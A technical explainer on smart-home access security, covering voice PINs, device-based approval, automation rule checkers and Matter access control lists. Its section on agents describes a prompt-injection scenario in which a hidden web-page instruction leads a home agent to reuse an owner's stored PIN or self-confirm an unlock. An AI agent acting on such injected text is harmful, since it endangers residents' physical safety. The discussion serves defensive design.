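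A spoken PIN shows only that the speaker knows it, and anyone in earshot can learn it. Schlage (2023) advises owners to change it regularly, like a computer password. The more a PIN protects, the more damage someone who overhears it can do. The security company Alarm.com's Alexa software uses one four-digit PIN for unlocking doors, opening the garage and disarming the alarm (*Alarm.com Skill*). The user can say the PIN in the same sentence as the command, so a visitor who hears that sentence once can do all three.

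Either Amazon or the alarm company may check the code. If the user creates a new voice code, Amazon stores it and sends the "disarm" command only after the user says it correctly. If the user prefers the alarm's existing PIN, Alexa passes it on and the alarm company checks it. The user then has one less code to remember, but anyone who overhears the PIN may also be able to use it at the alarm's keypad.

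For locks, Amazon's "unlock" message contains no field for a PIN. The manufacturer therefore depends on Alexa to have checked the code first.

### Apple's trusted devices

Apple uses the phone instead of a spoken secret. Users must unlock their device before Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can unlock a door, according to Apple's *Control your home with Siri*. Someone who asks Apple's HomePod speaker to unlock the door must likewise authenticate on an iPhone or iPad with their face, fingerprint or passcode. Without this check, a thief could have given the command through a window, because Siri on the HomePod could not tell voices apart at the time, according to iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*.

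This method proves that the person has the device and can unlock it. Apple's *HomeKit communication security* explains how possession is proved. When an owner sets up a lock, the phone and the lock exchange public keys, long numbers that each can use to check messages from the other. Each also has a matching private key, which it uses to prove its identity but never sends to the other. Intercepting the messages therefore doesn't reveal a reusable secret, as overhearing a spoken PIN would.

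A phone-unlock check fails if somebody borrows the phone while it is unlocked or knows its passcode. An owner whose phone is dead needs another way in, and the check is inconvenient for people with their hands full. In *Issue with Siri, HomeKit, Garage door, and needing to unlock iPhone first* (2023), a discussion on Apple's user forum, one owner wrote that only an Apple Watch had let him open his garage through Siri without unlocking his phone. A watch can stay unlocked while its owner wears it. Other owners look for ways to avoid the check, as in *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025).

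Apple's HomeView, a smart display announced in October 2026, can recognise up to six people by face or voice. It recognises a person only if their registered device is on the home's Wi-Fi and they have recently unlocked it (Miller, 2026, *Here’s how HomeView’s facial recognition works*). Someone who holds up a photograph of an absent owner should therefore fail, because the owner's phone is elsewhere. If the owner is upstairs with a phone they have just unlocked, face recognition is the only check left. After three attempts to fool it, HomeView asks the user to unlock their iPhone (Blake, 2026, *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained*). Shortly before the launch, Jadhav (2026), in *Apple plans face and voice recognition for smart home hub*, reported that Apple intended to use face and voice recognition for personalisation and keep the iPhone for stronger authentication.

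### Doors that unlock as the owner approaches

Some locks open without a command when the owner's phone comes near. The methods for detecting the phone differ mainly in how well they measure its distance.

Satellite positioning can be wrong by many metres, especially near tall buildings, so the door may unlock while the owner is still down the street or stay locked when they reach it. In 9to5Mac's *Smart Home Diary*, one owner asked Apple to let his front door unlock when his phone joined the home Wi-Fi, which he expected to be more reliable. But Wi-Fi often reaches the pavement, and a phone could reconnect and unlock the door while its owner is asleep indoors.

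Bluetooth locks usually estimate distance from the strength of the phone's signal, which walls and people's bodies weaken. Attackers can also relay the signal from a distant phone to make the phone seem to be at the door. Ultra-wideband radio instead measures how long a signal takes to travel. Radio waves cover about 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a precise clock can measure the phone's distance to within a fraction of a metre. Relaying the signal adds time, which makes the phone seem farther away.

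BGR's *5 New Features Added To Apple Home In iOS 26* describes the Aqara U400 as the first lock to work with Apple's ultra-wideband chip. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple Home adds new smart lock with auto-unlock that’s hands-free* that Schlage's Sense Pro would also use the chip, both to unlock and to lock. Schlage also lets the owner hold the phone or watch against the lock, which takes a deliberate movement. A lock that opens on approach may open when the owner only meant to walk past.

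Even a perfect distance measurement locates the phone, not its owner. If the owner has set the door to unlock without a face or passcode check, a thief who steals the phone outside the house could open the door by walking up to it.

| Check | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "yes" | Somebody heard the question | Anyone in range can answer |
| Spoken PIN | Knowledge | Others overhear or guess it |
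| Voice or face recognition | Likely identity | A copy of the voice or face may pass |
| Unlocked phone or watch | Possession, usually plus identity or a passcode | Somebody borrows it unlocked, or its battery is flat |
| Location or home Wi-Fi | Rough nearness of a phone | The door opens too early or while the owner is asleep |
| Bluetooth | Nearness of a phone | Signal strength misleads, or an attacker relays the signal |
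| Ultra-wideband | Precise nearness of a phone | A thief carries the phone to the door |

### When an agent relays the command

Google's exchange relies on the software between the user and the manufacturer to pass on what the person said. An ordinary voice assistant does this in a fixed way, but an agent decides what to send. If the manufacturer asks for a "yes", the only proof in the second command is the value "true". An agent that has misunderstood its user, or that is following a prompt injection, can fill in that value itself, and the manufacturer receives the same message as if the owner had agreed.

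An agent can't easily guess a PIN, but it can reuse one the owner has typed. Suppose an owner types 333444 into a chat on Monday so the agent can let in a plumber. The PIN is now in the conversation, and perhaps also in the agent's long-term memory and the developer's logs. On Thursday the agent opens a web page with a hidden instruction to unlock the back door. It can attach Monday's PIN to the unlock command, which will then pass the manufacturer's check. A limit of three wrong guesses does not help, because the first attempt is correct.

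The sample "disarm" message in Amazon's *Alexa, Arm My Security System* (2018) contains the PIN "1234" as readable text. Encrypting the connection can hide such a message from outsiders, but any program that writes it or passes it on in this form can still keep a copy of the PIN.

A single-use code would stop the agent from reusing it later, but the agent could still use it once on the wrong door unless the platform ties each code to one command.

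If the owner approves commands on a separate trusted device, the agent doesn't need to be given a secret. When the agent tries to unlock the back door, the platform sends a request to the owner's phone. The owner approves it with their face or passcode, and the phone signs the approval with a private key that the agent does not have. If the approval covers only that command and expires quickly, for example after one minute, the agent cannot reuse it.

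The platform must write the approval request shown on the owner's phone, because an agent that wrote its own could describe unlocking the door as locking it. The agent must also be unable to operate the phone. Otherwise, it could approve its own request, unless the phone asks for a face or fingerprint each time.

An unlocked phone is weaker evidence than this kind of approval, because the owner may have unlocked it to read a message. That makes little difference when the owner is holding the phone and talking to Siri, but an agent working in the background could send a command to unlock the door while the owner is reading. A platform that checked only whether the phone was unlocked would accept the command.

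Presence checks have the same weakness. In Google's keyfob example, the owner might be cooking dinner with the keyfob in the hall when a web page hijacks the agent. The keyfob is near the door, so the manufacturer does not ask for a PIN and the door unlocks. When an agent sends the command, it is therefore safer to require a presence check in addition to the owner's approval than instead of it. A presence check alone still has some value, because an owner who is at home may hear the bolt move and relock the door.

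Platforms can also block unlocking through a particular channel, such as voice. According to riddix's documentation for connecting Home Assistant locks through Matter, Google Home does not let users unlock Matter locks by voice, but they can still unlock them in its app. (Matter locks can also require a PIN for remote commands.) A similar rule would let an agent lock the door at night but leave unlocking to a person using the app.

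## Checking home automation rules before and while they run

A PIN or a permission applies to one command at a time, but two commands that the owner has authorised can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Many homes run automatic rules, like those on IFTTT, and people often add them months apart. Researchers have built some tools that search a home's rules for dangerous combinations before the rules run, and others that check each action just before it happens.

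### A smoke rule and a leak rule

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes a home with two SmartThings apps. One opens a water valve to supply the fire sprinklers when there is smoke. The other shuts the valve when a moisture sensor detects a leak. Each app works well alone, but in a fire the sprinklers wet the moisture sensor and the leak app cuts off their water. Stricter permissions would not help, because the leak app needs permission to close the valve to stop real leaks.

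To find such a problem automatically, somebody first has to write down what must always be true. Here it is "whenever there is smoke, the valve is open". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how conditions change over time, this becomes:

□ (smoke → valve = open)

The box means "in every state the home can reach", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". A state is one combination of conditions. This home has three conditions with two values each, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Two events are enough to reach a bad one:

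| Event and response | Smoke | Moisture sensor | Valve | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Dry | Closed | Holds |
| Smoke appears; the smoke rule opens the valve | Yes | Dry | Open | Holds |
| Water reaches the sensor; the leak rule shuts the valve | Yes | Wet | Closed | Broken |

The owner could change the leak rule to "shut the valve if there is a leak and no smoke". The sprinklers would then keep running, but a false smoke alarm during a burst pipe would let the house flood.

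Soteria's list of safety properties also requires the valve to be closed whenever there is a leak. If smoke and a leak occur together, no valve position satisfies both properties. Software can detect this contradiction, but a person has to decide that fire matters more than water damage.

### Searching the rules in advance

Model checking is an automated search for states that break a property. When the search finds such a state, it lists the events that led there, as in the table above, so that someone can see which rules to change. Soteria builds the states automatically from the apps' source code.

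Each device multiplies the number of states. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 readings give 4,500 combinations, so Soteria keeps only the values that matter to the code. If an app only ever sets the thermostat to 68 °F (20 °C), the model needs just two temperature values, 68 °F and anything else. On a laptop, Soteria took about 17 seconds to build a model with 180 states and milliseconds to check each property.

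Celik and colleagues checked 65 apps individually against 35 properties, and nine (14%) broke at least one. All nine were among the 30 that users had shared on a forum; the other 35 were official apps that SmartThings had reviewed. The researchers then checked 28 groups of apps that a household might install together. Three groups, with 17 apps between them, broke 11 properties, and all three included official apps. In one group, a change of mode, such as from "home" to "away", turned off the security system, a smoke detector and the heater.

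An app can violate a property and still do what its user wants. The researchers asked forum members about the flagged apps and received eight answers. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry, and a user explained that this reminded him to water his Christmas tree. Another app switched lights on and off in an empty house, which could make the house look occupied.

*IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) included users' settings and device failures in its search. The researchers checked 150 apps in 76 configurations against 45 properties and found 147 violations. Twelve occurred only when a device or connection failed. The researchers' own configurations produced 38 of the other 135, and those of seven student volunteers produced the remaining 97.

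One app, for example, controls either a heater or an air conditioner. Five of the seven students thought it controlled both and set it up that way, so in hot weather it would turn on both. Analyzing only the app's code would miss this mistake.

The longest chain involved four apps and left the main door unlocked while people slept. Turning off the lights put the home into night mode, and another app unlocked the door whenever the mode changed. That app's description suggested that it unlocked the door only when the user asked.

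In one failure case, an app never locked the door after everyone had left because a motion sensor was broken. None of the apps checked whether a device had carried out a command.

IoTSan searches only up to a chosen number of events, and it saves memory with a method that can skip some states. It can therefore show that a home is unsafe, but a search that finds no problems does not prove the home is safe.

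### How common unsafe rules are

In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined 19,323 different rules that people had published on IFTTT by May 2016. They labelled each trigger and action according to who could cause it and who could find out about it. They counted a rule as potentially unsafe if it let less trusted people control something or exposed private information to more people.

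By this measure, 49.9% of the rules were potentially unsafe. The figure falls to 37.0% without the rules whose safety depended on details such as who could open a shared folder. One risky rule opens a window when the house gets too warm. A burglar could trigger it by covering the air conditioner's outdoor exhaust. But many of the flagged rules were usually harmless, such as those triggered by a well-known news site.

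*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on 732 rules that 28 people had installed. The automated check flagged about 57% of them. After considering what each rule did and how its owner used it, the researchers found that just over 3% of all the rules could cause harm by revealing information, and 8.6% carried a serious risk of giving someone else control.

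Even if no rule is in both groups, only about 12% of the rules posed a realistic risk, so roughly four out of five warnings would have been false alarms. The participants came from home-automation forums and may have written their rules more carefully than other users. Still, the later study is the better guide to the danger in people's homes because it accounted for how participants used their rules.

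### Checking each action as it happens

A search in advance has to cover everything that might happen, whereas a run-time check only has to judge the next action. Celik, Tan and McDaniel, in *IOTGUARD*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. Before the owner installs an app, IoTGuard adds a check to its code ahead of every device action.
2. When something triggers the app, the app sends IoTGuard the event and the action it is about to take.
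3. IoTGuard adds both to a record of how events and actions are connected across all the apps, and compares the result with its policies.
4. IoTGuard approves or rejects the action, and the app acts only if it receives approval.

IoTGuard can also prompt the owner to decide instead of rejecting an action automatically. Celik and colleagues consider this less secure for people who install apps without understanding the warnings.

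*VetIoT* (2023), which rebuilt IoTGuard from its published description, removes a rejected action's newly added entries from the record before it sends the refusal. Otherwise, later checks would treat the action as if it had happened.

IoTGuard has a policy for conflicts like the one between the smoke and leak rules, but the owner must specify in advance which action to block. If the owner chooses wrongly, IoTGuard will stop the valve from opening and the sprinklers won't start.

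In a test with 20 deliberately flawed apps, IoTGuard stopped all 12 policy violations. In a simulated home with 29 devices and 65 published apps and IFTTT rules, it blocked 16 unsafe states involving 11 of the apps and rules. The checks added 17.3% to the running time of a single app and 19.8% when five apps interacted. Because the home was simulated, the researchers could not measure how often IoTGuard would block something a resident wanted.

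A run-time check can use only what has already happened. *PatrIoT*, a similar system tested on SmartThings and the open-source platform OpenHAB, therefore expresses its policies in a temporal logic that refers to the past. A policy could, for example, let a rule unlock the door only if a resident had arrived within the last two minutes. Run-time checks also suit AI agents, which have no fixed set of rules to search in advance.

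### Links through heat, light and smoke

Rules can also affect each other through the air in a room. For example, one rule turns on a heater, and the warmth triggers another rule that opens a window. *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (2018) found that 185 official SmartThings apps could form 162 such hidden chains, 37 of them highly risky. Many of these chains would not occur in a particular home, because a heater in the bedroom, for example, may never warm the sensor in the living room.

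In *IOTSAFE*, Ding, Hu and Cheng tested which links were real by switching on devices and watching the sensors. In a three-room apartment with 21 apps, the earlier method predicted 130 links. The tests took two hours and found 39, including 17 that the earlier method had missed. Many of the missed links were side effects, such as a heater drying the air.

Devices can affect each other physically in ways that bypass a policy. In one test of IoTSafe, a home had a policy against opening windows when nobody was there. An attacker started the robot vacuum, which set off a motion sensor and switched the home to "occupied" mode. The attacker then used a heater to trigger the rule that opens the window. IoTSafe detected the link between the vacuum and the sensor, but the owner still had to add a condition to ignore motion while the vacuum was running.

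Heat also builds up slowly and lingers. IoTSafe responds to a requested action in about 0.23 seconds, but the temperature sensors in the tests reported only every 8 or 15 minutes. In another test, a malicious app kept the heaters on despite a policy to turn them off at 80 °F (27 °C). Without prediction, the policy took effect about 11 minutes late, and the room reached 84 °F (29 °C) and could stay hot for 75 minutes. When IoTSafe predicted the temperature from how quickly each device warmed the room, it turned off the heater 18 minutes ahead and avoided the high temperature. A thermal cut-out would probably not have helped, because the heater itself was not overheating.

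In the same apartment, 55 of 170 temperature readings were above the limit. IoTSafe predicted 49 of them, or 53 (96%) counting warnings that came up to three minutes late. The published counts imply eight false alarms among the other 115 readings.

Ding and colleagues did not test locks or sprinklers, because operating them could be dangerous. For such devices, IoTSafe relies on the owner to confirm the predicted links or learns them from normal use. Sprinklers normally run only in a fire, so normal use might not reveal that they wet the leak sensor until there is a fire. IoTSafe also assumes that the policies never conflict, and its predictions leave out the effects of people and weather.

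### Language models as residents

*From Ideal to Real* uses language models to add people to the simulation. This method is a form of fuzzing, which tests a system with many varied inputs to find failures. Every 30 simulated minutes, a model received the time, the temperature, the humidity and the state of each device, and chose which devices to switch. The simulation used weather records from 2018 to 2023 and checked ten policies every minute.

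The home violated four of the ten policies without a language model, and violations of every policy became more frequent with one. The most frequently violated policies concerned temperature, humidity and keeping the window closed when everyone was away.

*From Ideal to Real* attributes the increase to the models' ability to imitate unpredictable human behaviour, but it does not compare their choices with those of real residents. Some violations may be the models' mistakes. Even a sample answer that the researchers gave the models to imitate gives the temperature as 0 °C in one sentence and 16 °C in another. The three models, two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2, date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. The simulated home was a single room with seven devices.

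The method can be useful even if the simulated residents behave unrealistically. If a model turns on the heater and the air conditioner together, the designer learns that no rule prevents it.

### Wrong policies and unsafe refusals

All these tools depend on the policies that people write for them. *From Ideal to Real* has another policy, besides the heater policy, whose wording differs from its formula. As worded, it requires the humidifier to be on when the humidity is above a threshold, which contradicts another policy that requires it to be off. Its formula instead requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too dry, which removes the contradiction. The software checks only the formulas, so an owner who read the sentences would misunderstand what it enforced.

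A language model could translate an owner's sentence into a temporal logic formula, but someone would still need to confirm that the formula matched the sentence's meaning. The owner could check this without reading the formula by looking at a few situations, such as "smoke and a wet floor", and what the policy would do in each.

Even a correct policy can cause harm if it relies on wrong information. Soteria and IoTGuard both require the door to be locked when the user is not at home. Suppose another rule unlocks the door for firefighters when there is smoke. If the home detects its owner by phone and the phone's battery is flat, the system may register the owner as away and keep the door locked. The owner can get out with the thumb turn, but the firefighters have to break in.

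A lost connection can also cause a refusal. Ding and colleagues describe an app that turns on a switch when a sensor detects water, but only after the policy server approves. If the switch runs a pump and the server is offline, the basement floods. For an app that turns on a heater, waiting for approval is usually safer.

Blocking repeated commands carries a similar risk. Soteria flagged one app for locking a door several times after it closed. Repeated commands can indicate a fault, but if the first "lock" command never reached the door, blocking the second would leave the door unlocked.

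## Access control in the Matter standard, 2022 to 2026

IoTGuard and similar systems check a command before it reaches the device. Matter adds a check inside the device, so a lock or an oven can reject a command that the platform has allowed. Matter is an open standard that lets devices from different manufacturers communicate over the home network. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group backed by Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung, among others, released the first version in autumn 2022.

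### Nodes, endpoints, clusters and fabrics

Suppose a home has a Matter lock, a Matter oven and a hub. Each is a node, meaning it has its own identity on the network. The hub is also a controller, a node that sends commands to other nodes, and a phone app can be one too.

A node has one or more numbered endpoints, each with its own functions. On the lock, endpoint 0 holds general functions such as the access control list (ACL), and endpoint 1 holds the locking functions. Each cavity of a double oven has its own endpoint.

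Endpoints contain clusters, which are groups of related functions. The Door Lock cluster contains the lock's state, its settings, and the commands to lock and unlock. An oven cavity has one cluster for its target temperature and another that reports whether it is running.

A fabric is a group of nodes whose certificates lead back to the same root certificate. The controller that creates the fabric normally issues these certificates. A lock can belong to several fabrics at once, for example one for Apple Home and one for Google Home, and it keeps a separate set of ACL entries for each.

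### How the lock decides

Nordic Semiconductor's *Access Control Guide*, written for developers who use the company's chips, explains how a device checks each request. If an agent's controller sends "unlock", the check has four steps:

1. The controller and the lock authenticate each other with their certificates and set up an encrypted connection. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter network security* describes this as mutual authentication, since each side has to prove its identity.
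2. The lock looks up the privilege that the request needs. Reading a value normally needs View, while changing a value or sending a command normally needs Operate. Some functions need more.
3. The lock searches its ACL for an entry that matches in four respects. The entry must grant a high enough privilege, name the authentication mode in use, include this controller among its subjects, and include the Door Lock cluster among its targets.
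4. If one entry matches in all four respects, the lock carries out the command. If none does, it replies "Access Denied" and the bolt stays where it is.

The authentication mode is usually "CASE", Matter's name for a certificate-based connection. The other mode is for messages to a group, such as all the lights in a room.

A device has no access control entries before first-time setup, so the new controller gets temporary full control by proving that it knows the setup code, which the manufacturer usually prints on the device. During setup, the controller installs a permanent entry that makes a controller of its choice, normally itself, the administrator.

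### Four privileges

The Connectivity Standards Alliance (2021) defines the privileges in its published data model, a machine-readable description of each cluster:

| Privilege | What it adds | Example on a lock |
|---|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state | Checking whether the door is locked |
| Operate | Using the device's main function | Locking and unlocking |
| Manage | Changing lasting settings | Changing how soon the door relocks itself |
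| Administer | Reading and changing the ACL | Giving another controller access |

Each privilege includes the ones above it in the table, according to matter.js, an open-source implementation of Matter. A controller with Manage can therefore also unlock the door, even if its owner only wanted it to adjust settings.

In Matter, adding an entry code to a lock requires the Administer privilege. This closes one of the gaps that researchers found on SmartThings in 2016, where an app with access to a lock could create a new code. A controller with only the Operate privilege can unlock the door, but it can't add a code that would still work after the owner removes the controller.

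### An entry for a lamp

Suppose the owner wants an agent to switch a lamp but have no access to the lock. The agent has its own controller, with the node number 7777. The lamp's ACL needs this entry:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Operate (3) | May send ordinary commands |
| Authentication mode | CASE (2) | Must connect with a certificate |
| Subjects | 7777 | Applies only to the agent's controller |
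| Targets | Cluster 6 on endpoint 1 | Covers only the lamp's on/off function |

If the agent should also dim the lamp, the owner's hub can add cluster 8, which controls brightness, as a second target.

Blocking the agent from the lock requires no ACL entry, because entries can only grant access and a request that matches no entry fails. But the lock's existing entries must not cover the agent by accident. An entry with an empty subject list applies to every node in the fabric that uses the same authentication mode, and an entry with an empty target list applies to the whole device.

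Empty targets are especially risky on a bridge, a device that connects non-Matter products to the network. A bridge might present a lamp as endpoint 3 and a lock as endpoint 4. Both share the bridge's ACL, so an entry with empty targets would let the agent unlock the door. In 2023, the security firm SCHUTZWERK listed overly broad ACL entries and bridges among the pitfalls for developers.

Nordic Semiconductor warns that its software can't add a single entry to the access control list and must rewrite the whole list, with each entry taking effect as the device processes it. An administrator that does not put its own entry first can lose access partway through the rewrite.

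Access control lists also have limited space. The Alliance's data model requires room for at least four entries per fabric, although Nordic's guide gives the minimum as three. A device must support at least four subjects and three targets per entry. A household with a hub and several agents, each with different permissions, could fill the list on a device that supports only the minimum.

#### Why pairing grants too much

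Owners usually connect a second platform by giving it a pairing code. Wang, Fang and colleagues found in *Hidden and Lost Control* that Apple Home, SmartThings and Google Home then place the new controller in a separate fabric. Because that controller goes through the setup process, it becomes an administrator of the device.

An owner who pairs an agent's controller with the lock in this way gives the controller the Administer privilege, even if the agent only needs to check whether the door is locked. The entry for the lamp works only if the agent's controller joins the owner's existing fabric as an ordinary member, which the owner's app has to support.

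### Why the list can't allow locking alone

The lock and unlock commands are both in the Door Lock cluster, and both require the Operate privilege. An entry in the access control list (ACL) can target a cluster, an endpoint or a device type, but not an individual command, so an entry that lets the agent lock the door also lets it unlock the door. SmartThings' lock capability has the same limitation.

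If an oven accepts both "start" and "stop", a controller with the Operate privilege on the cluster that handles these commands can send either. An owner who lets an agent turn off a forgotten oven therefore also lets it turn the oven on, unless something else prevents it.

One way around this is to use a setting, available on many Matter locks, that relocks the door a chosen number of seconds after any unlocking. The agent then needs only the View privilege, which lets it check the door and warn the owner if something is wrong.

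The platform can also filter commands. The hub keeps the Operate privilege on the lock, the agent has no access of its own, and the hub gives the agent a tool to lock the door but none to unlock it. This works, but the protection depends on the hub's software, because the lock would still accept an "unlock" command from the hub.

### Safeguards on the lock

The Door Lock cluster has several protections that apply even to controllers with Operate. matter.js reproduces their definitions from version 1.5.1 of the specification.

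A lock can require a PIN with every remote command, including the command to lock. An agent that locks the door at night would then need the PIN, and could reuse it to unlock the door.

The lock also limits guessing. The manufacturer or owner can allow 1 to 255 wrong codes before the lock blocks further attempts for 1 to 255 seconds. With three guesses and a 255-second pause, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take almost ten days, but with 255 guesses and a one-second pause, the pauses would add only about 39 seconds.

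Wrong codes count towards the same limit whether a controller sends them or someone types them at the keypad. An agent that keeps sending an outdated PIN could therefore lock a family member out of the keypad for a few minutes. A correct code resets the count, so an attacker would sometimes get extra guesses in a busy household.

Matter uses time limits on locks in two ways. The first is the "unlock with timeout" command, which relocks the door after a set time. Relocking moves only the bolt, so a door left open stays open, and only locks with a door sensor can report this.

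The second time limit protects against delayed messages. Before sending "lock" or "unlock", the controller must announce that a command is coming and how soon it will arrive. The lock rejects the command if it arrives later than that. The limit covers only the last step, from the controller to the lock. An "unlock" request delayed on a cloud server would still unlock the door, because the controller announces the command only when the request reaches it.

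Owners can also turn off remote locking and unlocking with one of the lock's operating modes. On some locks, a button on the inside starts a privacy mode in which nobody can operate the lock from outside. These modes are useful at night, but turning off remote commands stops the agent from locking the door as well as unlocking it.

After a power cut, some locks cannot detect the position of their bolt until it next moves, so they report their state as "null", meaning unknown. An agent that treats anything other than "unlocked" as locked would then tell the owner that the door is secure when it might be unlocked.

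### Safeguards on cooktops and ovens

The Matter specification requires cooktops to use the On/Off cluster's "OffOnly" option, which keeps the "off" command and removes "on" and "toggle". This requirement is in line with the safety standards that restrict turning cooktops on remotely.

Even an administrator can't turn on such a cooktop through this cluster, because the command does not exist. OffOnly therefore protects against a hijacked hub, while the ACL does not. OffOnly would not suit a front door, because it treats every sender alike.

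Each oven cavity reports whether it is stopped, running or in an error state. The commands to start and stop are optional, so a manufacturer can sell a Matter oven that reports its state but can't be started remotely. Under the specification, an oven that supports "start" should begin only if that is safe and its current state allows it. The oven has to use its own sensors to determine whether starting is safe.

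The specification also requires someone to be present to restart a device after a remote "stop", unless the device type and local rules allow remote starting. If an agent stops an oven by mistake, the oven may therefore stay off until someone comes home.

Like Google's sample oven, a Matter oven also rejects a target temperature outside its published limits.

### Blocking single commands

Version 1.4, from November 2024, added a second list, of access restrictions. Unlike ACL entries, these can forbid an individual command or stop a controller from reading or changing an individual value. They override the ACL, so they apply even to an administrator.

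In principle, a restriction could block "unlock" and leave "lock" available. But restrictions apply to a whole fabric, so blocking the agent would also block the owner's phone unless the agent had its own fabric. The manufacturer or a service provider controls the restrictions, and a controller can only request a review of them.

The Alliance designed the feature for equipment that a company manages for its customers, such as an internet provider's router. The standard allows it only on certain types of device, so owners can't use it as a general setting to stop agents from unlocking doors.

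Some devices would need an even finer distinction. Garage doors and gates, which joined Matter in version 1.5, have a single "move to" command that includes the target position. Blocking that command would stop an agent from closing the garage as well as opening it. To allow only closing, the device would have to check the target position in the command.

### People, agents and hubs

A subject in the ACL is a controller or a group of controllers, not a person. If a parent and a babysitter both use the family's hub, the lock receives the same node number from each. The "unlock" message also does not indicate whether a person pressed a button or an agent made the decision.

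The difference matters most with hubs, because most agents reach devices through one. In Apple's system, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the user's app sends a remote command to Apple's cloud, which checks that the user has permission and passes the command to a hub in the home. The hub then uses Matter to operate the device. A lock operated this way checks only the hub, which is usually the lock's administrator.

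An agent connected to such a hub can therefore do anything the hub allows. If the hub lets the agent control everything, even a carefully written ACL on the lock adds no protection against the agent. The ACL still blocks other nodes, such as a hijacked lamp that sends an unlock command.

A platform could make better use of the access control list by running two controllers. The first would send the agent's unattended commands, and it would be on the lamp's list but not the lock's. The second would send only commands that a person had just confirmed, and the lock would accept those. The lock could then enforce part of the permission tier without identifying the person, provided that the agent cannot access the second controller's private key and the platform checks each confirmation properly.

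When a device joins a Matter fabric, the controller verifies that the device is a certified Matter product, but the device does not check what kind of controller is adding it. Anyone, including an agent's developer, can therefore write a controller, and the main safeguard is the owner's decision to pair it.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The latest version in the Connectivity Standards Alliance's release history is 1.6.0, from June 2026. Version 1.3 added ovens, cooktops and other kitchen appliances in May 2024, and the highlights of later versions list no new kitchen appliances. The Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities* describes the additions of November 2025, where "closures" means products such as garage doors, gates and awnings.

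Version 1.6 introduces the "Joint Fabric", which several controllers administer together (Connectivity Standards Alliance, *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*). Every device in it is available to all of these controllers, so a household with two platforms no longer has to set up each device twice.

This convenience also means that an approval can extend to devices added later. If an owner lets an agent's platform join the Joint Fabric to manage the lights, then adds a front-door lock to the same fabric a year later, the platform gets access to the lock without another pairing code. The owner could avoid this by keeping the lock in a separate fabric, because a device can belong to a Joint Fabric and to ordinary ones at the same time.

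People may not use the feature for years. Matter 1.4 introduced an earlier method for sharing devices, Enhanced Multi-Admin (Connectivity Standards Alliance, *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes*), but no platform had put it into use by June 2026 (matter-smarthome, *Matter 1.6*).

Version 1.6 also lets a controller send a thermostat a suggestion instead of a command. The suggestion has a time limit and refers to one of the thermostat's presets, such as the setting for an empty house. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the owner's preferences and recent changes, and can reject it with a standard reason.

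For example, if someone turns the heating down by hand at 20:00 and an agent suggests more heat at 20:02, the thermostat can keep the manual setting. This suits agents because the thermostat has information the agent may lack, and the agent gets an explanation it can pass on. This arrangement protects the household only if the agent can only make suggestions, since a controller with enough privilege can still set the temperature directly.

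Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms can now report that somebody has taken them down. An agent or platform could then remind the owner to put the alarm back, or stop unattended cooking until the owner does.

### Security research on Matter

An ACL is only as reliable as the authentication before it. In *What's the Matter?*, Duttagupta, Kolozyan and colleagues (2025) compared Matter's two methods for starting a connection with the well-studied designs they are based on, and found weaknesses such as setup codes that are too easy to guess. They also examined the code of a certified implementation, which did not limit failed pairing attempts even though the standard relies on that limit. Developers have since fixed the reported vulnerabilities.

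The researchers also defeated several protections in Matter's threat model, including some against threats that it rates as high risk. They tested the design with mathematical proofs as well as practical attacks, so their results are strong evidence that the problems were not limited to one careless manufacturer.

#### Controllers that owners can't find

Wang and colleagues studied the apps that owners use to manage access. They tested 11 devices from eight manufacturers and found six types of flaw. Some apps listed only some of the controllers that had access to a device, which a guest could exploit to keep control after the owner had apparently removed them. Amazon's Alexa app did not list other controllers, so an owner could remove one only by resetting the device.

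The researchers found the clearest mismatch in Tuya's system. According to the app, a guest could only view and operate devices, but the device's ACL gave the guest's controller the Administer privilege. In a test, the guest reduced the owner's privilege to View. The owner could no longer operate the device, although the app still showed them as the owner of the home.

Tuya has fixed the problem, and Apple and Aqara said they would too. The Alliance acknowledged all the reported flaws and was considering changes to the standard. The tests date from before February 2025, so other apps may also have changed. An owner who disconnects an agent faces the same risk as one who removes a guest, because deleting the agent from an app may not remove its controller from the device's list.

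#### Copied controllers

*From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) examines what someone, such as a guest in a holiday rental, could do after a short time alone in a home. It describes seven flaws, three in Matter's design and four in how manufacturers implement it. Several products stored their private keys without encryption, so the researchers could read the keys and build a working copy of a controller.

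Other devices could not distinguish the copy from the original, because both had the same node number and valid credentials. The copy had all the original's privileges and also worked with devices the owner added later. Certificates were valid for more than ten years by default, so waiting for them to expire would not help.

The test home had two controllers, a commercial plug and bulb, and several development boards, too few to show how many products are vulnerable. For one controller, the researchers installed software to copy its memory instead of carrying out the physical attack. They recommend tying credentials to the hardware, encrypting stored keys, and having devices and controllers check each other regularly.

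*Trust Matters*, by the security company Nozomi Networks, describes another attack that required physical access. It reports the Alliance's reply that restrictive ACLs limit the damage from a compromised device. Nozomi Networks agrees but notes that this depends on manufacturers and platforms configuring the ACLs well. The reply is convincing for a lamp, which needs little access to other devices, but much less reassuring for a hub that administers every device in the home.

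#### Blocked and observed messages

An attacker can also cause harm without getting past the ACL. *MaDoS* (Zohdi and Antonioli, 2026) describes attacks that disrupt Matter connections. These can't unlock a door, but they could prevent a "lock" or "off" command from arriving, which is another reason to include a time limit in the original command.

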